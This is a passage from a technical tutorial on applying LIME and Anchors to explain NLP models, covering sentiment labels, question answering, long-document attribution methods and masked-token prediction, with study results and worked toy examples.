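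LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first sentence. This is correct for that sentence, because removing "not" leaves "This movie is bad". But a reader who assumes "not" is also positive in "not good" would see two positive words and expect a positive label. The model predicts a negative label, because "not" lowers the score when it comes before "good".

The anchor for the first sentence is "not" and "bad". The second sentence doesn't contain "bad", so the reader can see that the anchor doesn't apply. The reader still can't predict the second sentence's label from this anchor, but can avoid a confident mistake. The reader needs the second anchor, "not" and "good", to learn that this combination leads to a negative label.

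The example shows only that a LIME weight applies to one sentence and that the chart doesn't indicate how well it applies to others. It doesn't show that anchors describe negation better. A reader has to compare the two anchors to work out that "not" reverses the word after it, because neither rule includes this. The two LIME charts allow the same comparison, since the sign of "not" changes between them. With either method, a user who wants to know how a classifier handles a word should explain several reviews that contain it.

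### How far the methods agree

LIME and Anchors both explain a sentiment label by highlighting words. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested whether the two methods highlight roughly the same words, using classifiers simple enough for the right explanation to be clear. They explained only positive predictions, using restaurant, Yelp and IMDB reviews.

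Some of the classifiers were plain rules about which words are present:

- **"good":** Both methods picked out "good".
- **"good", or both "not" and "bad":** For a review with all three words, LIME gave the highest weight to "good" and smaller, equal weights to "not" and "bad". Anchors returned only "good", exactly as it did for the first rule. A reader of the anchors couldn't tell these two classifiers apart.
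- **Both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good":** LIME gave all four words the same weight. The anchor depended on how often each word occurred. If "very" occurs four times and the other words once, for example, "good" alone has a precision of 0.953 and can be the anchor, although the classifier never accepts "good" by itself.

The other classifiers were logistic regressions. In one, "good" had a coefficient of 5, "love" had −1 and all other words had 0. LIME found both "good" and "love", while Anchors returned only "good".

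For a broader comparison, Lopardo and Garreau ranked the words of each review by their true contribution to the logistic regression. If an anchor had three words, they compared both the anchor and LIME's top three words with the top three in this ranking. They calculated the overlap as in the earlier tests of Anchors.

| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
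| Overlap, Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Seconds per explanation, LIME | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Seconds per explanation, Anchors | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

The running times of Anchors on IMDB had a standard deviation of 165 seconds, so some reviews took many times longer than the average.

These results are good evidence against treating an anchor as a list of the most important words. They are weaker evidence that LIME is the better method, because the test measures exactly what LIME estimates, while an anchor only has to be sufficient. Lopardo and Garreau note that a sufficient set need not contain the words with the largest contributions. The classifiers also suited LIME's linear surrogate, so the comparison doesn't show whether LIME would do equally well on a transformer.

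### Do the explanations help people predict the model?

An explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this in their user study for Anchors, but they used tabular data and questions about pictures, not sentiment. Hase and Bansal included a sentiment task. Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM trained on excerpts from film reviews, with an accuracy of 80.9%.

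They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and used two kinds of test:

- **New reviews:** Participants studied 16 reviews with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for other reviews. They went back to the same 16 reviews, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- **Edited reviews:** Participants saw a review, the model's prediction and an edited version of the review, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

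In the study's first test, the explained reviews were different from the test reviews, so an explanation couldn't reveal the answer. The model was right on half of the test reviews and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true sentiment didn't help. Participants also had to answer every question, whereas those in the Anchors study could choose "I don't know".

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the text classifier's output 62.7% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after seeing explanations, and their average ratings of whether the explanations showed the model's reasons.

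| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype (shows a similar training example) | +3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary (shows edits that flip the label) | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to prove that the explanations are useless for text. LIME could have lowered participants' accuracy by about 9 points or raised it by about 11. On a second task, predicting incomes from tabular data, LIME significantly improved accuracy, by 11.3 points. One possible reason is that the same twelve or so attributes describe every person, while a new review consists largely of words that did not appear in earlier explanations.

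Asking users whether they like an explanation may not show whether it helps them. LIME had the highest rating on text but almost no measurable benefit. In the test with edited reviews, a higher rating didn't reliably go with a correct prediction. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

The "bittersweet" review shows why an explanation can fail in this test. Its anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which the edited version no longer contained, so the rule did not apply to the new text. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants saw explanations, and no method improved on the earlier answers. For "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", the edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME's weights correctly suggested that the label would stay positive. With LIME or the prototype explanation,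 5 of 6 answers were correct, compared with 3 of 6 before.

The study is from 2020, and its classifier is much simpler than current language models. The 2026 papers on LIME-LLM and MAnchors explained sentiment predictions by larger models, BERT and Llama 3. The LIME-LLM paper measured agreement with human-approved highlights, and the MAnchors paper mainly measured computing time. Neither result shows that a reader can predict these models better after seeing an explanation.

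### Finding a wrong reason

A classifier can give the right label for a reason that has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion. If most training reviews that mention a certain director are favourable, the model may learn to treat the name as a sign of a positive review. Accuracy on held-out reviews won't reveal this if those reviews come from the same source and contain the same pattern.

In the "funny moment" review, LIME listed "moment" as one of the two main positive words, which is suspicious because "moment", unlike "funny", doesn't express an opinion. The classifier may have learned that reviewers often write about "moments" when they praise a film, or "moment" may matter only next to "funny". The edit in the study kept both words, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing the classifier on "Pretty much sucks, but has a moment or two" and "Pretty much sucks, but has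 a funny scene or two" would help tell them apart.

LIME and Anchors can differ in such a case. Suppose a classifier gives 2 points for "Varga" (an invented director), 3 for "superb" and −1.5 for "dull", and adds a constant of −0.2.

| Review | Probability of "positive" | LIME weights, log-odds | Shortest anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga directs another dull film | 0.57 | "Varga" 2, "dull" −1.5 | "Varga" |
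| Varga directs another superb film | 0.99 | "superb" 3, "Varga" 2 | "superb" or "Varga" |

For the first review, both methods expose the problem. Replacing "Varga" with a name that the classifier ignores lowers the probability to 0.15, which confirms that the label depended on the name. For the second review, either word alone is sufficient, so Anchors may return "superb" and omit the name. LIME shows both words, so it is better for screening reviews for suspicious words, including reviews that the model labels correctly. An anchor containing only a name or a topic is stronger evidence about a particular prediction, because the rest of the review then hardly matters.

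Punctuation needs a separate check because LIME's default splitting treats punctuation marks as gaps between words. It never removes them, so they can't appear in the chart, even if an exclamation mark decides the label. A user who suspects a mark can supply a different splitting function, or delete the mark and query the model again. The replacement itself can cause the effect, as the comma example from Kim and colleagues showed, so users should check that a suspicious word or mark still affects the label under a second kind of replacement before blaming the training data.

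## Explaining an answer to a question

Explaining an answer to a question takes more decisions than explaining a sentiment label. The input has two parts, the question and the picture or passage it is about, and the answer can be several words long. Before running LIME or Anchors, the user must decide which part to perturb, whether perturbation may remove the answer's words from the passage, and what counts as the same answer. Each decision changes what it means for a word to be important.

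### Questions about images

The earliest examples of anchors for question answering use questions about pictures. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) kept the picture fixed and varied the question, using a bigram model, which chooses each word based on the one before it.

The system answered "banana" to the original question "What is the mustache made of?", and the anchor was the word "What". About 95% of the altered questions that contained "What" also got the answer "banana", including "What is the ground made of?" and "What is the man made of?". For "How many bananas are in the picture?", the system answered "2" and the anchor was "many". Altered questions that contained "many" got the answer "2" just as often, even when they were about zebras and planes.

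The anchors reveal the problem by showing how little of each question the system needed to answer "banana" or "2". These answers don't look suspicious by themselves.

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues found the same weakness in another system, using a different picture. The system answered "What animal is featured in this picture?" with "dog", and the anchor was again the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when the question was changed to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

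When asked "What color is the wall?" about the same picture, however, the system answered "white". That question also contains "What", but the anchor's precision applies only to altered versions of the animal question.

### The Anchors user study

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's answers. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the image part, the researchers used two pictures and a different question-answering system from the one in the "dog" example. They restricted this system from 1,000 possible answers to the five most common ones.

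For each picture, participants predicted the system's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after seeing one. Half saw a LIME explanation for the first picture and an anchor for the second, and the other half saw the reverse. Participants were told to make a prediction only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

In this study, precision is the share of participants' predictions that were correct, and coverage is the share of questions for which they made a prediction. The times are averages per prediction.

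| | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1, no explanation | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| Picture 1, LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| Picture 1, anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Picture 2, no explanation | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| Picture 2, LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Picture 2, anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

Participants with anchors were much more precise and faster, but they made fewer predictions than they had without an explanation. Multiplying the averages gives rough figures for the 20 questions about the first picture. A typical participant made about 14 predictions with LIME, 8 right and 6 wrong, and would have made about 6 with an anchor, nearly all of them right.

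LIME therefore led to more correct predictions in total, but also to many more mistakes. The anchor is better if a wrong prediction does more harm than no prediction.

Several features of the design limit what the results show:

- Participants could decline to answer, which favours explanations with clear limits. When Hase and Bansal made participants answer every question, neither method significantly improved predictions about text.
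- Only about 13 people saw each combination of picture and method, and there were only two pictures, with one explanation each.
- The questions without an explanation always came first, so practice may account for part of the improvement over them. It can't account for the difference between LIME and anchors.

The advantage of anchors was also less consistent in the study's other tasks, which used tables of data. After one explanation, participants predicted the outputs of a reoffending model with a precision of 97.8% with anchors and 98.1% with LIME. After two explanations of an income model, precision was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. Anchors did far better in the other two comparisons, with 100% against 68.3% for income after one explanation and 95.8% against 72.9% for reoffending after two. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

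These image systems are about a decade old. They gave the same answer to almost any question, which is a good reason to run this test on a current model, but it isn't evidence that a current model would fail.

### Varying the question, the passage or both

When the question is about a text passage instead of a picture, both parts of the input are words, and the user can vary either the passage or the question. Suppose the passage is "Mara opened the bakery in 1987. Leo bought it in 2004." and the question is "When did Leo buy the bakery?"

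An imaginary extractive model always answers with a year from the passage. It gives a year 3 points if "Leo" is in both the question and the year's sentence, and 1 point if "bakery" is in both. A softmax then converts the points to probabilities, making each year's probability proportional to e^points. The year 2004 has 3 points and 1987 has 1, so the probability of "2004" is 0.88. The table shows how deleting one word changes this probability.

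| Deleted word | Deleted from the question | Deleted from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Leo" | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| "bakery" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "When" | 0.88 | – |
| "1987" | – | 1.00 |
| "2004" | – | 0 |

Varying the question shows which of its words affect the model's answer. Here "Leo" matters and "When" doesn't, since this model would return a year even if the question were "Why did Leo buy the bakery?" We can also vary the passage to see which evidence the model used. "1987" gets a negative weight because it is a competing answer, and removing it leaves "2004" as the only candidate.

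Varying the question and passage together covers the whole input, but LIME by default gives all occurrences of a word one shared weight. It would delete "Leo" from both texts at once and couldn't show which occurrence mattered. A simple solution is to pass LIME only the passage and have the scoring function add the unchanged question before each query. A second run can then vary the question and keep the passage fixed.

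#### The answer's own words

Deleting "2004" lowers the score more than any other deletion, but only because an extractive model can't select a word that isn't in the text. If perturbations can remove the answer's words, those words will usually rank highest, and the reader learns little from that ranking. To find out why the model chose "2004" over "1987", the user should keep "2004" in every perturbed text and leave it out of the presence vector.

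The same choice changes the anchor. If only the passage varies and "2004" can be removed, the anchor is "Leo" and "2004". If "2004" is fixed, the anchor is "Leo" alone.

A model that generates its answer may know it from training and produce it without the passage, so it can be useful to include the answer's words among those deleted from the passage. If "2004" remains probable after its deletion, the model probably didn't need the passage to supply the year, but if the probability falls sharply, the model depended on the passage for it.

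#### Labels in the prompt

A prompt for a generative model often contains labels such as "Context:" and "Question:". Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users exclude these labels from the attribution because they are usually not of interest. Users can also exclude the question and attribute the answer only to the passage.

Labels can matter, however. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) gave small models a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. A version of Llama 3.2 with about 1.2 billion parameters gave the right year but added irrelevant comments on grammar. The second half of the label "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's top substitute would have turned the label into something like "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the response was more coherent and began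 "The answer is 1997", but a comment on grammar still followed. An analysis of why a prompt works badly should therefore score its labels at least once.

### Scoring the original answer

An extractive model gives each token in the passage a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it. A common target score is the product of the two probabilities for the original answer. If they are 0.90 and 0.89, the score is 0.80. Explaining the start and the end separately gives more detail, because some words may affect only where the answer ends.

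Shifted word positions and repeated answers can distort this score. Deleting a word from the passage moves all later words, so the scoring function has to find the answer's new position in each perturbed text. If the answer occurs more than once, the user also has to decide whether another occurrence counts as the same answer.

Anchors instead needs a yes/no rule for whether the answer has stayed the same. The strictest rule requires the model to select exactly the same words, but then a change from "in 2004" to "2004" counts as a different answer. Accepting any answer that contains the year avoids this problem and usually gives a shorter anchor.

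#### Generated answers

For a generated answer, the usual score is the probability that the model would produce the same tokens again. *ContextCite* (2024), which traces a response to the parts of the context it was based on, defines this as the product of the token probabilities, whereas Monteiro Paes and colleagues average their logarithms. For a single answer, averaging the logarithms instead of adding them divides every weight by the number of tokens, so the ranking stays the same. The choice matters when a user compares weights between answers of different lengths.

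When the whole answer is scored, small changes in many tokens can outweigh a large change in the one that matters. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, one of which is the year. Deleting the sentence that contains the year lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09 and leaves the other nine unchanged, so the total log-probability falls by 2.3. Deleting an instruction to answer in full sentences makes each of the other nine tokens 25% less probable, so the total falls by 2.6. LIME could then rank the instruction above the sentence that contains the year.

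A user who cares about the year can score only that token, but the earlier answer tokens may repeat information from the question. If the answer is "Leo bought it in 2004", the model has already received "Leo bought it in" when it predicts the year. Deleting "Leo" from the question may then have little effect on the score, even though the model needed the name when it first wrote the answer.

For interfaces that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways to compare the new answer with the original, including the similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. Depending on the model and the task, some of these scores produced explanations very similar to those based on log-probabilities. Embedding similarity can be misleading for short factual answers, because "in 1987" and "in 2004"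 may have similar embeddings although they contradict each other. Testing whether one answer implies the other better matches what the user wants to know.

#### Averaging over other tokens

Shilpika and colleagues compare the answer's probability with an average instead of deleting anything:

score of a token = log [P(answer with the token) / P(answer averaged over all tokens that could be in its place)].

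The average weights each candidate by the probability the language model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. A negative score means that a typical substitute would make the answer more probable.

This is close to input marginalisation for classifiers and shares its weakness of giving predictable words scores near zero whether or not the model uses them. In the experiments, with seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

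### Removing words until the answer changes

In the image examples, a single word was enough to keep the answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that extractive question answering can have the same problem. They used a procedure called input reduction:

1. Estimate how much each word in the question contributes to the model's confidence in its answer.
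2. Remove the least important word.
3. Repeat while the model selects exactly the same words from the passage, which stays unchanged throughout.

To find even shorter questions, they added a beam search, which follows several sequences of removals at once.

In one example passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened it to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

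On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the average reduced question had 2.27 words. People's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 with the original questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones.

Another example shows how the question loses its meaning. The passage says that the Panthers practised at a San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University.

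| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The columns give the model's confidence in the start and end of "Stanford University". "Broncos" was removed first, although nobody can tell which team the question is about without it. Confidence fell substantially only when "Where" was removed.

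#### A removable word is not always an ignored word

The experiment shows that the model can reach the same answer without "Broncos", but not that it ignored the word in the full question. With the full question, the model might match the team's name to the right sentence. Without the name, it might choose whichever part of the passage looks most like an answer, which could also be Stanford University. Words can also be redundant, so that either of two is enough and the model uses both when both are present.

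Replacing the word is a better test than deleting it. If the question asks about the Panthers, the correct answer changes to the San Jose State facility. A model that still answers "Stanford University" doesn't distinguish between the teams, at least in this passage. If it switches to the right answer, it does use the name, even though it could do without it. (Rules for rewording a question without changing its meaning belong to the later section on small edits.)

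Input reduction shows only that the answer stays the same after one particular set of deletions. An anchor has to keep the answer the same under almost any change to the other words, so a reduced question isn't an anchor either.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The model had never learned to be unsure about meaningless questions, so its confidence didn't reliably indicate whether a question still made sense. They trained the model further to spread its probability over many answers on reduced questions. The average reduced question then grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on normal questions hardly changed (77.4% before and 78.0% after).

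They also found that word weights can change abruptly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one word that had seemed unimportant. The weights for the full question may therefore not predict what happens after two or three deletions. The model dates from 2017, so the figures don't carry over to current models, but the procedure works with any model that returns a confidence score.

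### Generated answers over long passages

The main problem with a long document is the number of words. If LIME treats every occurrence of a word separately, it has to estimate 6,000 weights for a 6,000-word contract. Its default of 5,000 perturbed texts is too few to estimate them reliably, yet the model would still have to process about 15 million words. Most of the queries would measure words unrelated to the answer.

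#### Sentences first, then words

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores whole sentences. It then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and keeps each of the others as a single unit.

One version, C-LIME, also changes how LIME samples. It removes only a few units at a time and limits the number of perturbed texts to a small multiple of the number of units, such as ten times as many. At ten queries per unit, scoring every word in a passage of ten 20-word sentences would take 2,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 100, and splitting the highest-scoring sentence into words leaves 29 units, which take another 290.

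Removing few units also keeps the perturbed texts close to the original, so the weights describe small changes to the passage.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on SQuAD, using a model with 770 million parameters, and on summaries. They report that it identified the parts of the input that affected the output more reliably than two existing methods, including a version of LIME for generated text. They gave the existing methods at least as many queries as MExGen, and the LIME version used the same sentences and words. The improvement over that version therefore can't come only from using larger units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has since applied the procedure to three larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, explaining their answers to SQuAD questions first by sentence and then by the words of the top-ranked sentence.

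Starting with sentences can miss repeated evidence. If two sentences both state that Leo bought the bakery in 2004, deleting either one has little effect, so both may get low weights and neither will be split into words. Only removing several sentences at once can detect such evidence. Checking a passage for repetitions can therefore prevent the mistaken conclusion that the model didn't use it.

#### Narrowing the passage with a smaller model

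Even the first pass over a long document can be expensive if each word the model processes costs money. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs this pass on a smaller model, using LIME to find the relevant paragraphs and then the relevant sentences within them. The large model then scores only the words in those sentences, while the rest of the document stays in place.

They tested this on yes/no questions, which avoid the need to score long answers. The questions were about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (Qasper). To check an explanation, they deleted its highest-weighted words and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The table shows the average fall when a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did the narrowing.

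| Words deleted | Contracts, GPT-4o | Contracts, DeepSeek V3 | Papers, GPT-4o | Papers, DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Ordinary LIME with 1,000 perturbed texts scored 0 throughout. Deleting the 100 words it ranked as most important made no measurable difference to the answer. Computing all the weights with the smaller model also gave a score of 0, even with 10,000 texts.

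These results are strong evidence against running word-level LIME on a whole long document. They are weaker evidence for the benefit of the smaller model, since Liu and colleagues report similar results when the large model did the narrowing itself. The smaller model mainly saves queries. The comparison also leaves out methods such as MExGen, which narrow the passage in a similar way.

The final weights come from the large model, but the smaller model determines which words can receive a weight. If the smaller model misses a clause that the large model used, that clause can't appear in the explanation. A quick way to check for this is to delete all the selected sentences together and run the question again. If the large model still gives the same answer with the same confidence, it may have relied on something outside those sentences.

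#### A smaller model as a stand-in

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) goes further and queries the large model only once, to obtain the answer. A smaller open model then calculates the probability of that answer given each perturbed input. This makes probabilities available even if the large model returns only text, and it removes almost all the cost of querying that model.

The researchers compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier LIME-based method that queries the large model for every perturbed text. They marked the five words they considered most influential in each of 50 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. The large model was GPT-4o mini, and the stand-in was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. RoPE-LIME matched the marked words better, with an F1 score of 0.508 against 0.368 for gSMILE.

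This test measures plausibility, not whether the stand-in explains GPT-4o mini correctly. If GPT-4o mini can answer a question from its training alone but the smaller stand-in relies on the passage, RoPE-LIME would highlight words that GPT-4o mini didn't need. Checking for this would require deleting the highlighted words and querying GPT-4o mini again. RoPE-LIME also discards the sign of each weight, so a word that made the answer less probable looks the same as one that made it more probable.

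In a second experiment, Picov and Goru used sentences as units and 418 questions whose supporting sentences people had already marked. Their sampling method, which removes several sentences at once, did better than removing one at a time. With 9 to 11 sentences, for example, its F1 was 0.455, compared with 0.272. But they chose the best settings for each group of questions using the same questions they report results on, so the difference may be smaller on new ones.

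#### Training an explainer in advance

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026) describes ESCI, a method that collects 20,000 responses in advance from the model to be explained and uses them to train a small network. For a new prompt and response, the network estimates which sentences of the prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the response, without querying the large model again.

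The main test used short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts, so it is only indirect evidence about question answering. It compared how well the model preserved the chosen sentence's meaning when it received only the selected facts and when it received only the others. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME on sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |
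| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI came close to LIME on this measure, which uses a separate model to judge whether the new text implies the original sentence. When the comparison used embedding similarity instead, LIME was far ahead, with 0.301 against 0.023 for Llama. Part of that lead may come from facts that the biography repeats word for word, which LIME finds easily.

The paper calculates that ESCI needs fewer queries than LIME after 20 prompts, because its version of LIME uses 1,000 queries for each. But the prompts average about 15 sentences. At ten queries per sentence, as in the C-LIME example, each prompt would take about 150 queries, and ESCI would need fewer in total only after about 133 prompts. Deleting one sentence at a time takes about 15 queries per prompt, which raises that number to more than 1,300 prompts. Training an explainer is therefore worthwhile for someone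 who audits the same model on the same kind of task every day, but not for someone with a few answers to explain.

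## Explaining a masked-token prediction

Filling a blank is like choosing a sentiment label from about 30,000 options instead of two, so LIME and Anchors can explain a filled blank once the user has chosen a target score. There appears to be no published study that does this, although some work comes close:

- Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, present a toolkit that explains BERT's blanks, but with gradients. It includes neither LIME nor Anchors.
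- ferret includes LIME, but lists language modelling only as a planned feature. ferret's *Tasks Documentation* covers classifying texts, comparing two sentences and labelling names.
- *Comparative Study of Language Models on Cross-Domain Data with Model Agnostic Explainability* (2020) takes its idea from LIME and masks one word at a time, but it explains classifiers.

The procedure below is therefore a construction from parts that researchers have used separately. Its faithfulness on blanks is untested.

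### Choosing the target score

Every perturbed text keeps the blank. The user chooses one candidate token and explains its probability, its log-probability, or the difference between its log-probability and a second candidate's.

The probability is the easiest to read, but it suits only likely tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.002, deleting a word can lower that probability by at most 0.002. A change in log-probability measures the ratio between two probabilities, so it also works for unlikely tokens. Explaining the difference between two candidates' log-probabilities shows why the model ranks one above the other. With a softmax output, this difference equals the difference between their raw scores, so other tokens' scores don't affect it.

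In an example from Wallace and colleagues, BERT predicted the missing word in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", giving "nurse" a probability of 47.1%, "woman" 16.4% and "doctor" 10.0%. The gradients highlighted "her" and "emergency". Their toolkit reduces each word's gradient to its length, which is never negative, so the display can't show whether "her" favours "nurse" over "doctor". LIME could show this if the target score were the log-probability of "nurse" minus that of "doctor".

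The scoring function should return scores for only the chosen candidates, not the whole vocabulary. For 5,000 texts and BERT's 30,522 tokens, the full output has about 150 million numbers. LIME also explains label 1 by default, which in the full output would be the token with ID 1.

### The "Paris" example

The example is the sentence "Paris is the capital of ___", with invented probabilities. "Is", "the" and "of" stay in place.

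| "Paris" | "capital" | Probability of "France" | Natural log | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.0019 |
| kept | removed | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.0012 |
| removed | kept | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 |
| removed | removed | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 |

With equal sample weights and no ridge penalty, each LIME weight is again a difference between two averages. The two texts with "Paris" average 0.775 for "France" and the two without it average 0.035, so "Paris" has a weight of 0.74. For "capital", the averages are 0.50 and 0.31, so its weight is 0.19.

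| Target score | "Paris" | "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "France" | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Log-probability of "France" | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| Log-probability of "France" minus that of "Italy" | 6.21 | 0 |

On the log scale, each weight corresponds to a factor by which the word multiplies the probability of "France". The weight of 3.17 for "Paris" means a factor of about 24 (e^3.17), and the weight of 0.69 for "capital" means a factor of 2. The actual factor is 19 or 30 for "Paris" and 1.6 or 2.5 for "capital", depending on whether the other word is present. On the probability scale, the effect of "capital" varies much more. It adds 0.35 to the probability with "Paris" present and 0.03 without it, and its weight of 0.19 matches neither.

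In the last row, "capital" gets zero attribution because it points this imaginary model toward a country, which helps "France" and "Italy" equally. The third target is therefore the better choice for explaining why the model chose "France" rather than another country. The first two also give weight to words that only narrow down the type of answer.

### Keeping track of the blank

LIME can delete the mask token whose prediction it is meant to explain. BERT's tokenizer writes this token as `[MASK]`, and LIME's default splitting treats the brackets as separators and MASK as an ordinary word. A custom splitting function that omits MASK from the list of words it returns prevents the problem. If a language model fills the gaps in the perturbed texts, the user also has to exclude the target mask token, or the language model will fill that too.

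Deletion also moves the blank, so the scoring function has to find it again in each perturbed text, as with an extractive answer.

A full stop after the blank can also affect the prediction. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) put one after every blank at the end of a sentence so that BERT would be more likely to predict a single final word than the beginning of a phrase. LIME's default splitting leaves this full stop in place.

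#### A second blank

Replacing a removed word with the mask token keeps the other words in position but adds a second mask, so the scoring function needs the target's position. ferret's LIME code always replaces removed tokens this way because its option to delete them is unfinished. Anyone who adapts the code to masked-token prediction will have this problem in nearly every perturbed text. The code also generates only n² perturbed texts for a sentence of n tokens, up to 5,000, so a nine-token sentence gets 81.

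BERT can handle a few extra mask tokens. Its training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces four fifths of those with the mask token, so about 12% of a typical training text is masked. LIME removes about half the words, far more than in training.

Two adjacent blanks can be difficult to fill even when the sentence has no others. In an example from *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021), a BERT model had to fill two adjacent blanks, and neither of the correct words, "followed" and "them", was among its likely candidates. The model found both words when they were blanked one at a time. Its training had not included any sentence with two consecutive blanks.

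The words next to the target are the most likely to get misleading weights. If masking "of" in the "Paris" sentence lowers the probability of "France", the model may rely on "of", or it may predict poorly when two words in a row are masked. Deleting "of" or replacing it with another preposition helps distinguish these explanations.

#### Words that need several tokens

A masked language model can fill each blank with only one token. Ettinger left out test sentences whose expected word was missing from BERT's vocabulary, but a user may need to explain a prediction of such a word.

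Suppose the tokenizer splits "Liechtenstein" into "Liech", "tens" and "tein". The user can insert three blanks and add up the log-probabilities of the three pieces. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (2023) compares two ways to do this. The older one hides one piece at a time and leaves the others visible, so "Liech" and "tein" almost give away "tens". The improved version also hides all later pieces of the same word:

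log p("Liech", with three blanks) + log p("tens", with "Liech" filled in) + log p("tein", with "Liech" and "tens" filled in)

This takes three queries per perturbed text. *LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (Sharma, Pandey and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs fewer queries. Its system chooses among five candidates for a blank. It uses a single blank and averages the scores of each candidate's tokens there, which ignores their order.

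"Liechtenstein" and "France" are still hard to compare, because the three blanks for "Liechtenstein" indicate that the missing text has three tokens. The two scores therefore come from different inputs, and their difference partly reflects the number of blanks.

### Anchors with 30,000 possible answers

For Anchors, the user has to decide when a filled blank counts as unchanged. The obvious rule is that the most probable token stays the same. To find the anchor for the "Paris" sentence under this rule, we need some assumptions that the probabilities alone don't provide:

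- Without "Paris", some other token is more probable than "France". A probability of 0.05 doesn't guarantee this, since a token can be the favourite among 30,000 with only 5%.
- "Is", "the" and "of" have no effect.
- Each word outside the rule stays with probability one half, independently of the others.
- The required precision is 0.95.

The anchor is then "Paris" alone, because "France" has a probability of at least 0.60 whenever "Paris" is present, so it must be the top token. The table adds two other rules. For the last one, we also assume that the top token is a country if "capital" is present, but not if both "Paris" and "capital" are missing.

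| What counts as unchanged | Precision of the empty rule | "capital" | "Paris" | Both | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" is the top token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | "Paris" |
| "France" has at least 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | "Paris" and "capital" |
| The top token is any country | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | "Paris" or "capital" |

The same four model outputs lead to different anchors under different rules, so a reader can't interpret an anchor for a blank without knowing which rule the user chose.

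#### When a synonym takes over

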